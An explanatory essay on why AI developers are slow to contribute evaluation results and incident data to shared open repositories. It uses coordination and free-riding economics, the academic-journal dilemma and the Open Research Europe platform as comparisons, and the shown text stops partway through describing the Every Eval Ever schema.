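# Why AI developers are slow to put evaluation results and incident data into shared open systems

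## Why no one wants to move first

Companies that build AI models test them before release and, less regularly, afterwards. A test may measure how many programming problems a model solves, how often it refuses dangerous requests, or whether it keeps to the permissions its operator gave it. An *evaluation result* is a score or finding from such a test, together with the settings used, such as the wording of the questions, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. Developers also learn from *safety incidents*, in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or went beyond what its operators had authorised. Most of this knowledge either stays inside the company or sits in company reports, on leaderboards that rank models by score, or in log files that other companies' software cannot read.

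*Shared open infrastructure* means formats, repositories and rules that anyone may use and contribute to and that no single user controls. It would bring evaluation results and incident data together, so outside researchers could check a score, compare two models on the same questions, or notice that a failure at one company resembles a failure at another. Developers would also save some of the money they now spend on repeating each other's tests. They have still been slow to join such systems. Economic research helps explain why, though most of it was developed by studying telephones, typewriters and mainframe computers.

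Suppose a developer is a week away from releasing a model and has tested it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The engineers used an *evaluation harness*, software that puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and writes a log. The release report will include only one number from that log, the average. The Every Eval Ever project has set up a common repository and asks contributors to follow a *schema*, an agreed list of fields and formats for every record. Such a repository could also hold the *item-level data*, meaning the model's answer and score on each question.

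An AI developer may have several reasons to put off the decision to contribute until after its next release. Converting its logs to the shared format can take an engineer days. A new repository has few readers until more developers contribute. The developer can download whatever its rivals post there even if it posts nothing itself. Its item-level data may also include answers that its lawyers would not want to see in a court filing.

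The product manager, the head of research and the lawyer have each raised a different barrier. A remedy for one can leave the other two unchanged, so it is unhelpful to group them all under "incentives", as people often do.

### Coordination

A system has a *network effect* when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the field, distinguishes direct from indirect network effects. Speakers of a language benefit directly from every new speaker. Buyers in a market benefit indirectly from more buyers, because these attract more sellers. A repository of test results could have both effects. Each developer's scores are more informative when they can be compared with other developers' scores, and programmers write analysis tools for the format that holds the most records.

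*Switching costs* are the money, time and other things a user gives up by changing from one system to another. For an AI developer, they would include rewriting the logging code and losing easy comparison with its own older scores. Network effects and switching costs together can produce *lock-in*, in which users stay with a system because they would be worse off leaving on their own, even if most would prefer another.

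Suppose ten developers use an old system, and each gets a benefit of 1 for every other developer using it. A new system gives the same benefit plus a fixed 3, but switching subtracts 1. If all ten stay, each gets 9. If all ten move, each gets 9 + 3 − 1 = 11, so everyone would like the group to move. But a developer that moves alone has no fellow users and gets 3 − 1 = 2. Whether the next developer should move depends on how many have already moved.

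| Already on the new system | Next developer stays | Next developer moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 11 |

If three developers have moved, the fourth would get 5 by moving and 6 by staying, so it loses by moving. Once four have moved, the fifth would get 6 by moving and 5 by staying, and each later developer gains more by moving than the one before. Four is therefore the *critical mass*, the number of users who must have moved before the next one gains by moving.

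Every developer loses value during the transition. When four of the ten have moved and six have not, each gets 5, down from 9. The group's total value falls from 90 at the start to 50 at this point, before reaching 110 at the end. The first developer to move does not get back to its original 9 until eight of the ten have moved. This is the *first-mover disadvantage*, the loss to whoever changes systems or discloses before the others do, and a developer can want to avoid it without being timid or short-sighted.

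The ten developers could each sign a promise to move on an agreed day if all the others do. Signing is safe, because a developer doesn't have to move if any of the others back out. When the day comes, no developer gains by staying behind while the other nine move, because it would be alone on the old system and get 0 instead of 11. The promise therefore needs no enforcement. The hard part is getting ten organisations to believe, at the same time, that the others mean it.

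Railways had this problem with gauge, the distance between the rails. According to the EH.net article *Path Dependence*, new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favoured another, and existing lines were reluctant to change unless their neighbours changed too. A company that wanted a better gauge had to coordinate with its neighbours as well as pay to move the rails. Academic authors are similarly reluctant to leave established journals unless others leave too.

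### Free riding

*Free riding* is using what others contribute without contributing. It needs a separate example, because here trust alone does not help.

Suppose the ten developers share a repository that anyone can read. Each contribution gives each of the ten a benefit of 1, including the contributor, who gives up 4 to make it. If all ten contribute, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. If only one contributes, it gets 1 − 4 = −3. A developer that abstains while the other nine contribute gets 9, the highest possible payoff.

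A developer gains 1 from its own contribution and gives up 4 to make it, so contributing leaves it 3 worse off no matter how many others contribute. No critical mass of contributors would change that. Yet each contribution the developers withhold would have given the group 10 in return for the 4 given up.

A promise to contribute together is not enough here, because a developer that expects the other nine to keep their word gets 6 by keeping its own and 9 by breaking it. In the case of the new system, it got 11 by keeping its word and 0 by breaking it. So although a promise was enough to move ten developers from one system to another, it will not fill an open repository unless somebody can check who has contributed and penalise those who have not.

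Economists call a good public when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and the supplier cannot keep anyone out. In *Open Scholarship and the need for collective action*, Neylon, Belsø and colleagues (2019) describe how research moved closer to that condition as digital files replaced print. They note that economic theory does not predict that competitive markets will supply such goods, including shared repositories. For example, they report that free packages such as Matplotlib, NumPy and pandas, which scientists use widely to compute and draw graphs, may depend on the irregularly funded work of three to six people.

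One solution is to let only contributors read the repository. A developer that abstains while nine others contribute then gets 0 instead of 9, and joining them brings it 6. If k others have already joined, a newcomer gets k + 1 − 4, which is above zero once k reaches four. Exclusion therefore turns free riding into a coordination problem, because developers can reach this critical mass by jointly promising to contribute. But the repository is then no longer open, and outside researchers who wanted to check the scores are excluded along with the free riders.

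### The cost of disclosure

A *disclosure cost* is the harm a developer suffers by publishing a result or incident: damage to its reputation, legal exposure, or knowledge passing to rivals. The contributor bears this harm no matter how many others join. A plaintiff can use an incident report against the company that wrote it even if nine other companies have written their own.

If such a cost is 1 per developer in the example of the new system, moving together still yields more than staying, 10 against 9, but the critical mass rises from four to five. If the cost is 3 per developer, moving together yields only 8, so none of the ten would sign, and they would stay where they are even if they trusted one another completely.

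Some of the harm that developers fear from publishing shrinks when their rivals publish too. A developer that alone publishes its model's failures looks worse than its silent rivals, but it looks ordinary once they have published theirs. Coordination can remove this first-mover disadvantage. The harm that remains after everyone has published comes from disclosure itself. Its size depends partly on what readers infer when a developer stays silent, which economists study in the theory of voluntary disclosure.

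Openness makes this barrier harder to overcome. When developers must join a network to benefit from it, even a reluctant one eventually joins. If nine others have joined and disclosure reduces a developer's benefit by 3, joining yields a net 8 and staying out yields 0. An open repository doesn't create this incentive, because a reluctant developer can read everyone else's results without publishing its own.

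A company's stated reasons are a poor guide to which barrier it faces. It is more useful to ask whether the company would join if it knew that all the others would. A developer with only a coordination problem would join. A free rider would stay out unless the project needed every developer to go ahead. A developer with a lot to lose from disclosure would refuse even if that stopped the project.

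### When groups switch and when they stay put

Economists began modeling these situations in earnest in the 1980s. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) showed that when firms have complete information and identical preferences, the benefits of a common standard do not trap an industry in an inferior one if a better one is available.

If the ten developers decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones did, the tenth will certainly move once the other nine have. The ninth can foresee this, so it moves too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier developer, back to the first, which can move alone and be sure of ending with 11. On this argument, no developer is left as the lone mover with only 2.

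The first developer will move only if it is sufficiently confident that the others will follow. Suppose it expects the others either all to follow, with probability p, or all to stay, and that it keeps its 9 by staying. Moving is worth 11p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds 9 only if p is greater than 7/9, or about 78 percent. Ten developers could therefore all want the new system but remain on the old one indefinitely because each is only 70 percent sure that the rest will follow. Farrell and Saloner found that this "excess inertia" can arise when information is incomplete, and they discuss how far communication can overcome it. Communication should help most when everyone wants the same thing. Farrell and Klemperer warn that coordination is hard when adopters prefer different outcomes, perhaps because each has a history with a different system. Companies that have each built their own evaluation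 harness fit that description fairly well.

Full information may not be enough either if an *installed base* of existing users and equipment forces the change to be gradual. Farrell and Saloner (1986) study this case in *Installed Base and Compatibility*. Early adopters then bear a disproportionate share of the temporary burden of incompatibility. In the ten-developer example, the first to move gets 2, then 3 when a second joins, then 4, and so on, while the last to move gets 11 immediately, so every developer would rather move last.

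The same paper describes an opposite danger, "excess momentum". If the new standard wins, it strands the people who relied on the old one, and those who switch have little reason to consider that loss. With test results, that would include anyone with years of older scores that can't be compared with the new ones. The promise of a better standard can also delay adoption of a decent one that is already available. Farrell and Saloner conclude that announcing a product in advance can be critical to whether an innovation succeeds. The economists David Dranove and Neil Gandal later found that news of DIVX, a competing home video disc format, delayed the adoption of the DVD.

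So far every user has wanted the switch. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, looked at firms that may not. In their model a buyer's willingness to pay has two parts, a basic value that varies from buyer to buyer and a value v(y) that grows with y, the number of people the buyer expects to find on the same network. Buyers form their expectations, and then firms decide how much to sell. The price that a firm can charge is

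p = A + v(y) − z

where A is the highest basic value that any buyer places on the product and z is the number of units that all the firms sell together. If the products do not work with one another, y is the expected number of that firm's own customers. If they do, y is the expected number of customers in the whole industry.

When products are incompatible, the model can have several outcomes, depending on what buyers expect. If they expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. When products are compatible, the only outcome is that the firms share the market equally and sell more in total than they would with incompatible products.

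A firm that already has more than an equal share loses by moving to one. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to resist compatibility even when it would raise welfare, while small or weak firms tend to favour it, sometimes when it would reduce welfare. In an invented example, a leader earns 10 and its rival earns 2. If they adopt a common standard, each earns 8 and pays 1 for the conversion. Their joint profit rises from 12 to 14, but the leader's falls from 10 to 7, and the standard needs the leader's consent. If the rival can pay the leader 4, the leader ends with 11 and the rival with 3, so both agree. Without that payment, the leader blocks a change that would have benefited its rival and all the buyers.

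In Katz and Shapiro's model, even firms that can pay one another freely sometimes pass up a worthwhile standard, because part of the benefit goes to buyers and the firms cannot collect it from them. This applies fairly well to evaluation results, since researchers, regulators and the public would gain from comparable scores and developers cannot charge them for it. The rest of the model needs more careful application, because developers sell models but give their scores away. A leading developer that resists a common repository is probably protecting its freedom to choose which tests appear beside its model's name, a motive that Katz and Shapiro's equations do not include.

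### The QWERTY dispute

How often do people really get stuck in this way? For a long time economists argued about it by way of the typewriter.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives one side's account of how QWERTY became the standard keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at an early version of the layout by trial and error while trying to keep type bars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. New mechanisms were by then eliminating the jamming problem, and a competing "Ideal" keyboard had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. The industry was nonetheless settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

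David traces this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and grew up around Remington's keyboard. He names three conditions. First, typists' skills had to match employers' machines, which he calls technical interrelatedness. Second, there were economies of scale, since each typist trained on QWERTY gave employers more reason to buy it, and each purchase gave typists more reason to learn it. Third, trained typists could not easily unlearn the skill, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. As evidence that the result was a bad one, David cites US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He wrote that how much of the world works this way was "an open empirical issue".

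The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that nobody had shown QWERTY to be much worse than the alternatives. They considered the technical evidence weak and mixed, or consistent with a small gap of perhaps a few percent. If the gap is that small, it is sensible for an experienced typist not to retrain, and we don't need a network effect to explain the choice. They also pointed out that keyboards had competed vigorously in public typing contests and in shops, so the winner presumably suited the typists of the day. In later work they criticized the wider theory, arguing that many supposed network externalities are ordinary price movements and that ownership and contracts can take care of many others.

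David was not persuaded and replied in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* he complained that critics had misjudged what his ideas imply for policy. Others have since raised further doubts. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that QWERTY and its relatives abroad, such as AZERTY and QWERTZ, were each highly efficient adaptations to their own users' needs. Spulber (2008) notes that the European Commission was badly wrong when it predicted that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate other players.

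The sceptics are right that the survival of an old system is weak evidence of lock-in. Developers who keep their own log formats may be stuck with them, or the formats may suit their tests. To demonstrate lock-in, one would have to show that most developers would gain if all of them changed. But the argument from ownership is less reassuring here than it is for keyboards or software. The owner of a proprietary network can afford to pay people to join early because it will profit when the network is large, whereas shared open infrastructure by definition has no such owner.

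### Remedies

Economics offers a handful of ways out, and the two numerical examples give some idea of what each would cost.

A *converter* lets users of one system work with users of another. Katz and Shapiro point out that a single firm can build a converter without anyone's agreement, whereas every participant must accept a common standard. Honeywell did this in the 1960s with a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's. A converter that preserved all nine connections would give a lone mover 9 + 3 − 1 = 11, minus the cost of building it, and the mover would no longer need a critical mass. Preserving eight of the nine would still be enough. Using two systems side by side has much the same effect. Households bought DVD players while they still owned video recorders, and a developer can send its scores to a repository and keep publishing them in its own reports. This suggests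 that coordination may be a lower barrier for evaluation results than it was for railway gauge. But a converter only works on logs that a company has released, and it doesn't give companies a reason to release them.

Joint commitments help with coordination, but their size matters. Four developers who move together reach critical mass, but each drops from 9 to 5 until others follow. Members gain without any followers only if the group includes at least nine of the ten developers. Preventing free riding takes more than a promise. The ten could hand their results to a third party that publishes only when all ten have delivered, so a developer that held back would get 0 instead of 9. This would work for a single batch, but less obviously for results that arrive every month. Katz and Shapiro also warn that when some of the firms in an industry make an agreement, they have no reason to count the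 losses of those outside it, so they may standardise when it would be better for everyone if they did not.

Subsidizing early movers costs less than it might seem when the problem is coordination. If each developer expects nobody to follow it, the first needs 7 to be no worse off than if it had stayed, the second needs 5, the third 3 and the fourth 1. A funder that paid slightly more than 16 in total would bring about a change worth 20 to the group. A guarantee might cost nothing, if the funder promised to cover the early movers' losses only if nobody followed and that promise persuaded the others to move. Preventing free riding costs more, because every contributor needs a little over 3 for each contribution for as long as the repository runs. Neylon and colleagues see research funders as the main actors able to drive change, provided the communities concerned trust them.

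Another approach, which needs no funder, is to make the new system useful even to a developer that adopts it alone. Video recorders caught on partly because households could tape broadcasts with them before there were many films to rent. In the ten-developer example, though, the new system's own advantage would have to rise from 3 to more than 10 before a developer gained by switching alone.

Finally, mandates can address all the barriers, because a government can require everyone to move, or to contribute, and fine those who do not. But governments can make a bad decision or fail to make one. The United States first approved a colour television standard whose broadcasts existing sets could not show, and soon had to replace it with a compatible one. It declined to choose a standard for stereo sound on AM radio, and the economists Stanley Besen and Leland Johnson argued in 1986 that this had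 stalled the technology. Large buyers can sometimes have the same effect as a regulator. In the late 1970s, US federal agencies used their purchasing rules to push makers of mainframe computers towards compatibility. Farrell and Klemperer, who think that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, favour a "thoughtfully pro-compatibility public policy".

A mandate deals with the disadvantages of disclosure more crudely than with coordination or free riding, by forcing developers to accept them. A company that must file a report still gives its rivals and its opponents in court whatever the report contains, so it has an incentive to include as little as the rule allows. To reduce those disadvantages, a legislature would have to limit what others may do with a report once they have it.

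## Academic journals and the failure to leave them

Researchers write articles for academic journals without pay, and other researchers review them, usually also unpaid. University libraries then buy access from the publishers, or the authors' universities and funders pay a fee so that anyone can read the article. Librarians and researchers have complained about the prices for more than thirty years. Distributing a paper online now costs very little, yet researchers still send their best work to the same journals.

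*Replacing academic journals* (Brembs, Huneman and colleagues, 2023) describes the failure to leave journals as a social dilemma in which "every player is at a disadvantage if they move (first)". Universities hire and promote people partly by where they have published, so a researcher who gives up the well-known journals alone damages her career. If her whole field left at the same time, hiring committees would have to judge everybody some other way. Similarly, a library that cancels its subscriptions alone cuts its readers off from articles they need, because everyone else still publishes in those journals. If all the authors had already moved to open platforms, the library could cancel and its readers would miss little new work.

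Publishers lose however the change happens, and according to Brembs and colleagues, they use their profits to delay reform. The four leading publishers have also bought or built tools for searching the literature, analysing data, writing and publishing. A university that buys these tools as a package will struggle to replace the supplier later, because no common standard lets another company's tools take over the work. Switching therefore becomes harder the longer everyone waits.

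Brembs and colleagues also think the delay makes research less reliable. High prices leave libraries with little money for better software and support staff. Without these, researchers lose time to clerical work, and reviewers have trouble getting the data and code behind an article, so they miss more errors.

### What journals cost and what they charge

Brembs and colleagues estimate that publishers' profit margins are above 40 percent and that public institutions pay around ten times what a competitive market would charge. Neither estimate describes the whole industry, and a margin above 40 percent is a figure for the most profitable companies. Wenzler's *Scholarly Communication and the Dilemma of Collective Action* (2017) cites an estimate of 20 to 30 percent for the average journal publisher's profits, with Elsevier possibly reaching 40 to 50 percent.

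The factor of ten comes from earlier work by one of the same authors. In *Current market rates for scholarly publishing services*, Grossmann and Brembs (2021) priced each step of a hypothetical new publisher's work, from handling a submission to typesetting and long-term storage. They used suppliers' price lists, quotations and figures from publishers, and assumed that reviewers would remain unpaid. They estimated that a representative article would cost about $400 to publish. Subscriptions bring in about $4,000 per article, at the low end of the estimates they cite. But the ratio depends on the kind of journal.

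| Kind of journal | Cost per article | $4,000 divided by the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Representative article | about $400 | 10 |
| Paid editors, half of submissions rejected | about $600 | 6.7 |
| Paid editors, 90% rejected, 1,000 articles a year | $771 | 5.2 |
| Paid editors, 90% rejected, 100 articles a year | $1,054 | 3.8 |

According to Grossmann and Brembs, the usual fee when authors pay instead of readers is $1,400 to $2,200, or 3.5 to 5.5 times the $400.

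*Counting the costs*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, reports that publishers disputed the estimate. A Springer Nature spokesperson said it underestimated the cost of peer review, since the company had assessed more than 1.4 million manuscripts in a year to publish 370,000. An executive at Elsevier's parent company made a similar point, citing 2.5 million manuscripts assessed and 564,000 published. Brembs replied that the calculation already included this work. By the publishers' own figures, they reject about three quarters of submissions, which is between the 50 and 90 percent rejection rates for which Grossmann and Brembs calculated costs. The cost would then be between $565 and $1,054, and the price four to seven times as much, so the objection is fair but leaves most of the gap between cost and price unexplained.

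More seriously, the calculation excludes management, sales, marketing, paywalls, lobbying and investment in new technology. In its example of a $4,000 article, $600 goes on publishing, $1,200 is profit, and the other $2,200 goes on these excluded items. An open system would need no paywalls and hardly any sales staff, but it would still need managers and programmers, so universities would save less by switching than the factor of ten implies. They would probably still save a good deal. According to *The political economy of academic publishing* (2021), journal quality does not sufficiently explain the differences in journal prices, which may be due to publishers' market power.

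### Why libraries keep paying

Wenzler, a university library dean, begins with the economist Mancur Olson's argument that members of a large group often fail to act for a benefit they all want. A library that spends part of its subscription budget on open journals helps readers everywhere, but its own readers, who judge the librarian's work, lose access to something. It is safer for her to buy the subscriptions she can afford and wait for other libraries to pay for the open system, which is free riding even if she would much rather not.

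Publishers sell journals in ways that make it hard for libraries to leave gradually. They bundle hundreds or thousands of titles into one "big deal", so a library that tries to move part of its spending elsewhere risks losing access to all of them. They also charge each institution roughly as much as it can pay. Wenzler reports that universities granting master's degrees paid less than $100,000 a year on average for a collection of Elsevier journals that cost most large research universities over $1 million. The smaller universities therefore have less reason to join a revolt against the publishers, because the large ones pay most of the total.

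Most researchers hardly notice any of this, because they can usually read what they need and the library pays. In a 2015 survey of 2,020 authors that Wenzler cites, whether a journal was open access mattered relatively little when they chose where to publish. He adds that subscriptions are still a fairly small item in most university budgets. So many researchers may want to leave, but only mildly. In the ten-developer example, each member gained 2 if all of them moved, whereas many researchers might gain almost nothing.

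California's public university system, a very large customer, cancelled its contract with Elsevier over costs and returned two years later, in March 2021. The new agreement cost the system's libraries 7 percent less than the old one, Pesquisa FAPESP reported, and let its researchers pay to publish openly in Elsevier's journals. If Elsevier really charges several times its costs, a 7 percent discount was a small gain for two years without a contract.

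Wenzler proposes that libraries act together. They could ask legislators to regulate the largest publishers' prices, form an international union to bargain with those publishers, or buy or build their own publishing platform. Under each option, universities would pay for their authors to publish, and everyone could read for free. This is a good answer to free riding because it gives a rich university a reason to pay without excluding any readers.

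### Leaving a research database

Universities have a related problem with the publication databases they use to find literature, monitor their own research and compare departments. Many Dutch universities still rely on proprietary platforms, although open alternatives such as OpenAlex and OpenAIRE exist. Lee's *Advancing Open Research Information in the Netherlands* draws on 19 interviews at 14 institutions to explain why.

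Lee's interviewees gave three kinds of reasons. Different parts of a university have built the proprietary tools into their daily work, and some know or care little about the open movement. Careers still depend on publication counts and the established systems that produce them. Companies also keep buying projects that began as community efforts, so universities hesitate to invest in new ones.

The fear of a takeover can keep a university from moving even when it trusts the others to follow. In the earlier example, a developer moved first only if it was more than 78 percent sure that the others would follow. Suppose a university has the same threshold and is 90 percent sure of the others, but gives the open database only an 80 percent chance of staying independent. Suppose it also thinks a takeover would leave the university as badly off as moving alone. If the two risks are unrelated, the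 chance that both turn out well is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, which is too low for the university to move. A promise from the other universities doesn't reduce the risk of a takeover, but rules that stop anyone from selling the database would.

Lee recorded what universities believe holds them back, and they could be wrong. But Invest in Open Infrastructure's *What Do Institutions Need to Know Before Choosing Open Infrastructure?* (2025) found similar worries in interviews with people who choose, run or fund such systems. They wanted to know what an open system would really cost, whether its funding would last, and which other institutions already used it. The last question puts new systems at a disadvantage, because they have few or no users to point to.

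### A way out through funders

Brembs and colleagues think the technology to replace journals already exists, and they count more than 700 tools that could be part of a replacement. Their proposal is mostly about who would control that replacement and who would pay for it.

They begin with open standards, published rules for how systems store and exchange articles, data and code. If all suppliers follow the rules, a university can move its articles from one company to another, much as it can change its email provider. To write and enforce these standards, they propose a governing body answerable to researchers, like the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. They also treat the consortium as a warning about corporate influence, and point to CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment, which does not admit commercial members.

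Universities could then buy publishing services by competitive tender, as they buy electricity. Procurement rules normally require public bodies to invite bids, except when only one company can supply the product, and only one company sells any given journal. If several suppliers could host the same articles, the exception would no longer apply. Bidders would have to compete on price, and a university unhappy with its supplier could switch when the contract ended. Under the proposal, market regulators would insist on such tenders.

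To start the shift in spending, Brembs and colleagues propose that research funders require universities to provide open publishing infrastructure before they can receive grants, as funders already do with certain other facilities. The Wellcome and Templeton World Charity foundations already use grants in a similar way, refusing to fund applicants whose institutions evaluate researchers by the journals they publish in. Finland applies milder pressure through its national formula for funding universities, which gives certain openly accessible work 20 percent more weight.

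A funder can do this at less risk than anyone else because it has no career or readers to lose and was going to spend the grant money anyway. It can also apply the condition to every applicant on the same day, so no university has to go first. In the ten-developer example, a grant worth more than 7 to each developer would make moving the better choice whatever the others did. If they all complied, the funder would pay every grant as planned and spend nothing extra.

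The threat could still hurt the funder. If a strong university refuses to comply, the funder must either turn down good research or back down. The funder also wants people to notice the work it pays for, and articles in famous journals get noticed. A large funder, or several acting together, could probably withstand these losses, but a small one acting alone might not.

Funders and universities have tried open-access policies, with mixed results. Wenzler cites a count of 769 such policies in January 2016, most of them at universities and other research institutions. Most university policies only requested open access, and even strict ones usually allowed exceptions or a delay of about a year. He saw no significant effect on journal prices.

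Plan S, an agreement among research funders, was stricter and required immediate open access to the articles they paid for. Publishers adapted by charging for publication, so the articles became free to read but the money still went to the same companies. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, Springer Nature's 2020 agreement with German universities set an average fee of €2,750 per article, and the journal *Nature* was charging €9,500. Herzog (2026), in *Academic publishing as a public good*, adds that such fees shut out authors from poorer universities and give journals a reason to accept more articles. Brembs and colleagues would instead make funding conditional on the infrastructure a university maintains, a requirement that publishers could not satisfy just by changing whom they bill. No large group of funders has tested this yet.

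### People who would rather stay

Some researchers may stay with journals because it suits them, and not because they cannot coordinate, as the argument has assumed so far. A professor with a long list of articles in top journals owes part of her standing to the belief that those journals matter. If her field adopted another way of judging work, she might rank lower, even if all her colleagues switched on the same day. Her position resembles that of the market leader in Katz and Shapiro's model, where the leader resists a common standard because it would lose its lead. She can also agree in public that the journals are dreadful and regret that nobody can organise an exit, which makes her hard to distinguish from someone who wants to leave but cannot.

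Herzog, writing just after she stepped down as a journal's co-editor, has watched academics at university meetings "fight tooth and nail" against proposals to stop paying publishers' fees. The proposals were for a single university to stop paying, which would have left its researchers to move alone. Researchers who wanted to leave the journals but couldn't do so alone would also fight this, so the opposition doesn't show that these academics were defending their privileges.

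Her other example is harder to explain as a failure to coordinate. Some academic associations own journals and use the income from publishers to subsidise their conferences. They would lose that income even if every journal became open at once, so a joint promise to move would not persuade them unless somebody also replaced the money.

Researchers' reactions to a binding rule can help show whether they are trapped in the journal system or comfortable with it. Olson observed that union members who never go to meetings still vote by large majorities to make dues compulsory, because each is willing to pay if the rest must pay too. Researchers who are trapped should likewise welcome a rule that moves everyone together. Most university policies only request open access, which suggests limited enthusiasm. But a university that binds its own staff is still moving alone, so a rule covering a whole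 country would be a better test.

The objection seems partly right, and it matters most for the funders' remedy. Brembs and colleagues expect researchers to change their behaviour once funders remove the bad incentives and the new system saves them time. Those changes should be enough for a researcher who was waiting for others to move, but maybe not for a professor on the hiring committee who still looks first at journal names.

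### Open Research Europe

The European Commission set up its own publishing platform, Open Research Europe, in 2021. It published work from EU-funded projects, free for anyone to read, and the Commission chose its operator by competitive tender. The platform puts a manuscript online after a formal check, then posts the reviewers' reports alongside it.

National research funders later signed a declaration of intent to open the platform to other research. More organisations, including the French research agency CNRS, joined after January 2025, bringing the group to 16, according to Ouvrir la science's *A major development for Open Research Europe (ORE)*. In 2026 CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, became the new host. The Brussels Times' *Open access publishing expands as EU platform scraps fees for 11 countries* puts the budget for 2026 to 2031 at nearly €17 million, of which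 the Commission is to pay up to €10 million. Public Knowledge Project's *The New Open Research Europe Platform Is Live* (2026) announced that the new version was running by 3 November 2026. It uses the project's free software, Open Journal Systems, which another host could also install.

The platform combines several of the earlier remedies. It kept its name when it changed hosts, which a library cannot arrange for a journal that a publisher owns. A group of the funders oversees the service, with a scientific advisory board, according to CERN's *Open Research Europe*. Anyone can read the articles, while the funders' money extends free publishing to researchers in the 11 contributing countries, much as Wenzler suggested. More than 1.5 million researchers there can now publish on it, and a paper needs only one eligible co-author, according to the Swiss news site Moneycab's *Europäische Open-Access-Plattform*.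 Libraries did not have to cancel subscriptions first, nor did authors have to give up journals altogether.

The platform is still tiny. It published more than 1,200 articles in its first five years, or about 240 a year, while Springer Nature published 370,000 in one year. The new budget is roughly €2.8 million a year, so at the old rate each article would cost almost €12,000, more than *Nature* was charging. To bring that down to €600, the platform would have to publish about 4,700 articles a year, nearly twenty times as many as before. Part of the budget presumably pays for setting up the new system, and wider eligibility should bring in more articles. But the 1.5 million people allowed to publish there may not do so as long as a paper in a famous journal does more for their careers.

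Libraries have their own smaller-scale method, called "subscribe to open". A publisher asks a journal's subscribers to keep paying, and if enough do, it makes that year's articles free to everyone. Herzog, writing in July 2026, thinks this could suit broad journals that volunteers would struggle to run. Libraries could free ride, but she argues that many librarians care about public access and often pay less than they did for the old subscription. If too few renew, the publisher can put the journal back behind a paywall, so each library has some reason to think its payment matters.

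Both methods need someone to keep paying. The journal *GMS German Medical Science* relied on public money and charged its authors nothing. As that money ran short, it introduced a €500 fee for articles submitted from 1 September 2026, which does not cover the cost of production, according to *About the future of GMS German Medical Science*. A funder risks little by moving first, but it can also withdraw more easily than the authors and editors who followed it.

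## Shared repositories for benchmark scores

People who test AI models use many small systems, none with the standing of a famous journal, and few careers depend on which ones they use. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen evaluation harnesses. Three widely used ones are HELM, from Stanford University; lm-eval-harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI; and Inspect AI, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Each writes its logs in its own format. HELM, for example, splits the log of a single run across at least four files, while Inspect AI puts everything into one. Testers usually publish the scores without the logs.

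Nobody loses standing by adopting a new common format, so it should meet less resistance than a new way of publishing research. Testers who had to give up a harness would still need to put effort into switching.

### Two scores for one model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in the paper that introduced the model. MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, ran the leaderboard with the evaluation software lm-eval-harness. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the company's engineers then ran three versions of the test code on the same questions.

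The versions worded their prompts slightly differently and used different methods to decide which answer a model had chosen. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The code from the benchmark's creators compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM scored what the model would write, so a model got no point if it gave some irrelevant word the highest probability. The third version, lm-eval-harness, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each letter together with its text.

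| Model | Creators' code | HELM | lm-eval-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower under lm-eval-harness and fell behind Falcon 40B, while GPT-NeoX 20B scored about 7 points higher. Because the differences go in both directions, adding a fixed amount to every score would not correct for the harness. A team that had reproduced LLaMA 65B perfectly and tested its copy with lm-eval-harness might have thought its training had failed.

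Volunteers later changed lm-eval-harness to match the creators' code, and HELM's method changed too. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) drops an approach from an earlier version of HELM, reruns the major models with standard prompts and compares the results with the developers' own scores. So even the label "MMLU, tested with HELM" is incomplete without a version number.

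The choice of software matters at least as much for *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools, as it did for the older LLaMA 65B. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the computations in published research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 percent when run in a program called Claude Code and 42.2 percent in another called CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2 percent in Claude Code and 51.1 percent in CORE-Agent. A reader who saw only the CORE-Agent scores would conclude that the newer model was worse.

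### What a record contains

Every Eval Ever stores such details with the score. Researchers in the EvalEval Coalition, which studies how people test AI, launched it in February 2026, after a 2024 workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It consists of a schema, converters and a public repository on Hugging Face.

About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the schema, and about 110 commented more informally. The schema included a field only if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it, and the designers expected that others could report it too. Each record describes one run of one model and has up to five blocks.

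| Block | What it holds |
|---|---|
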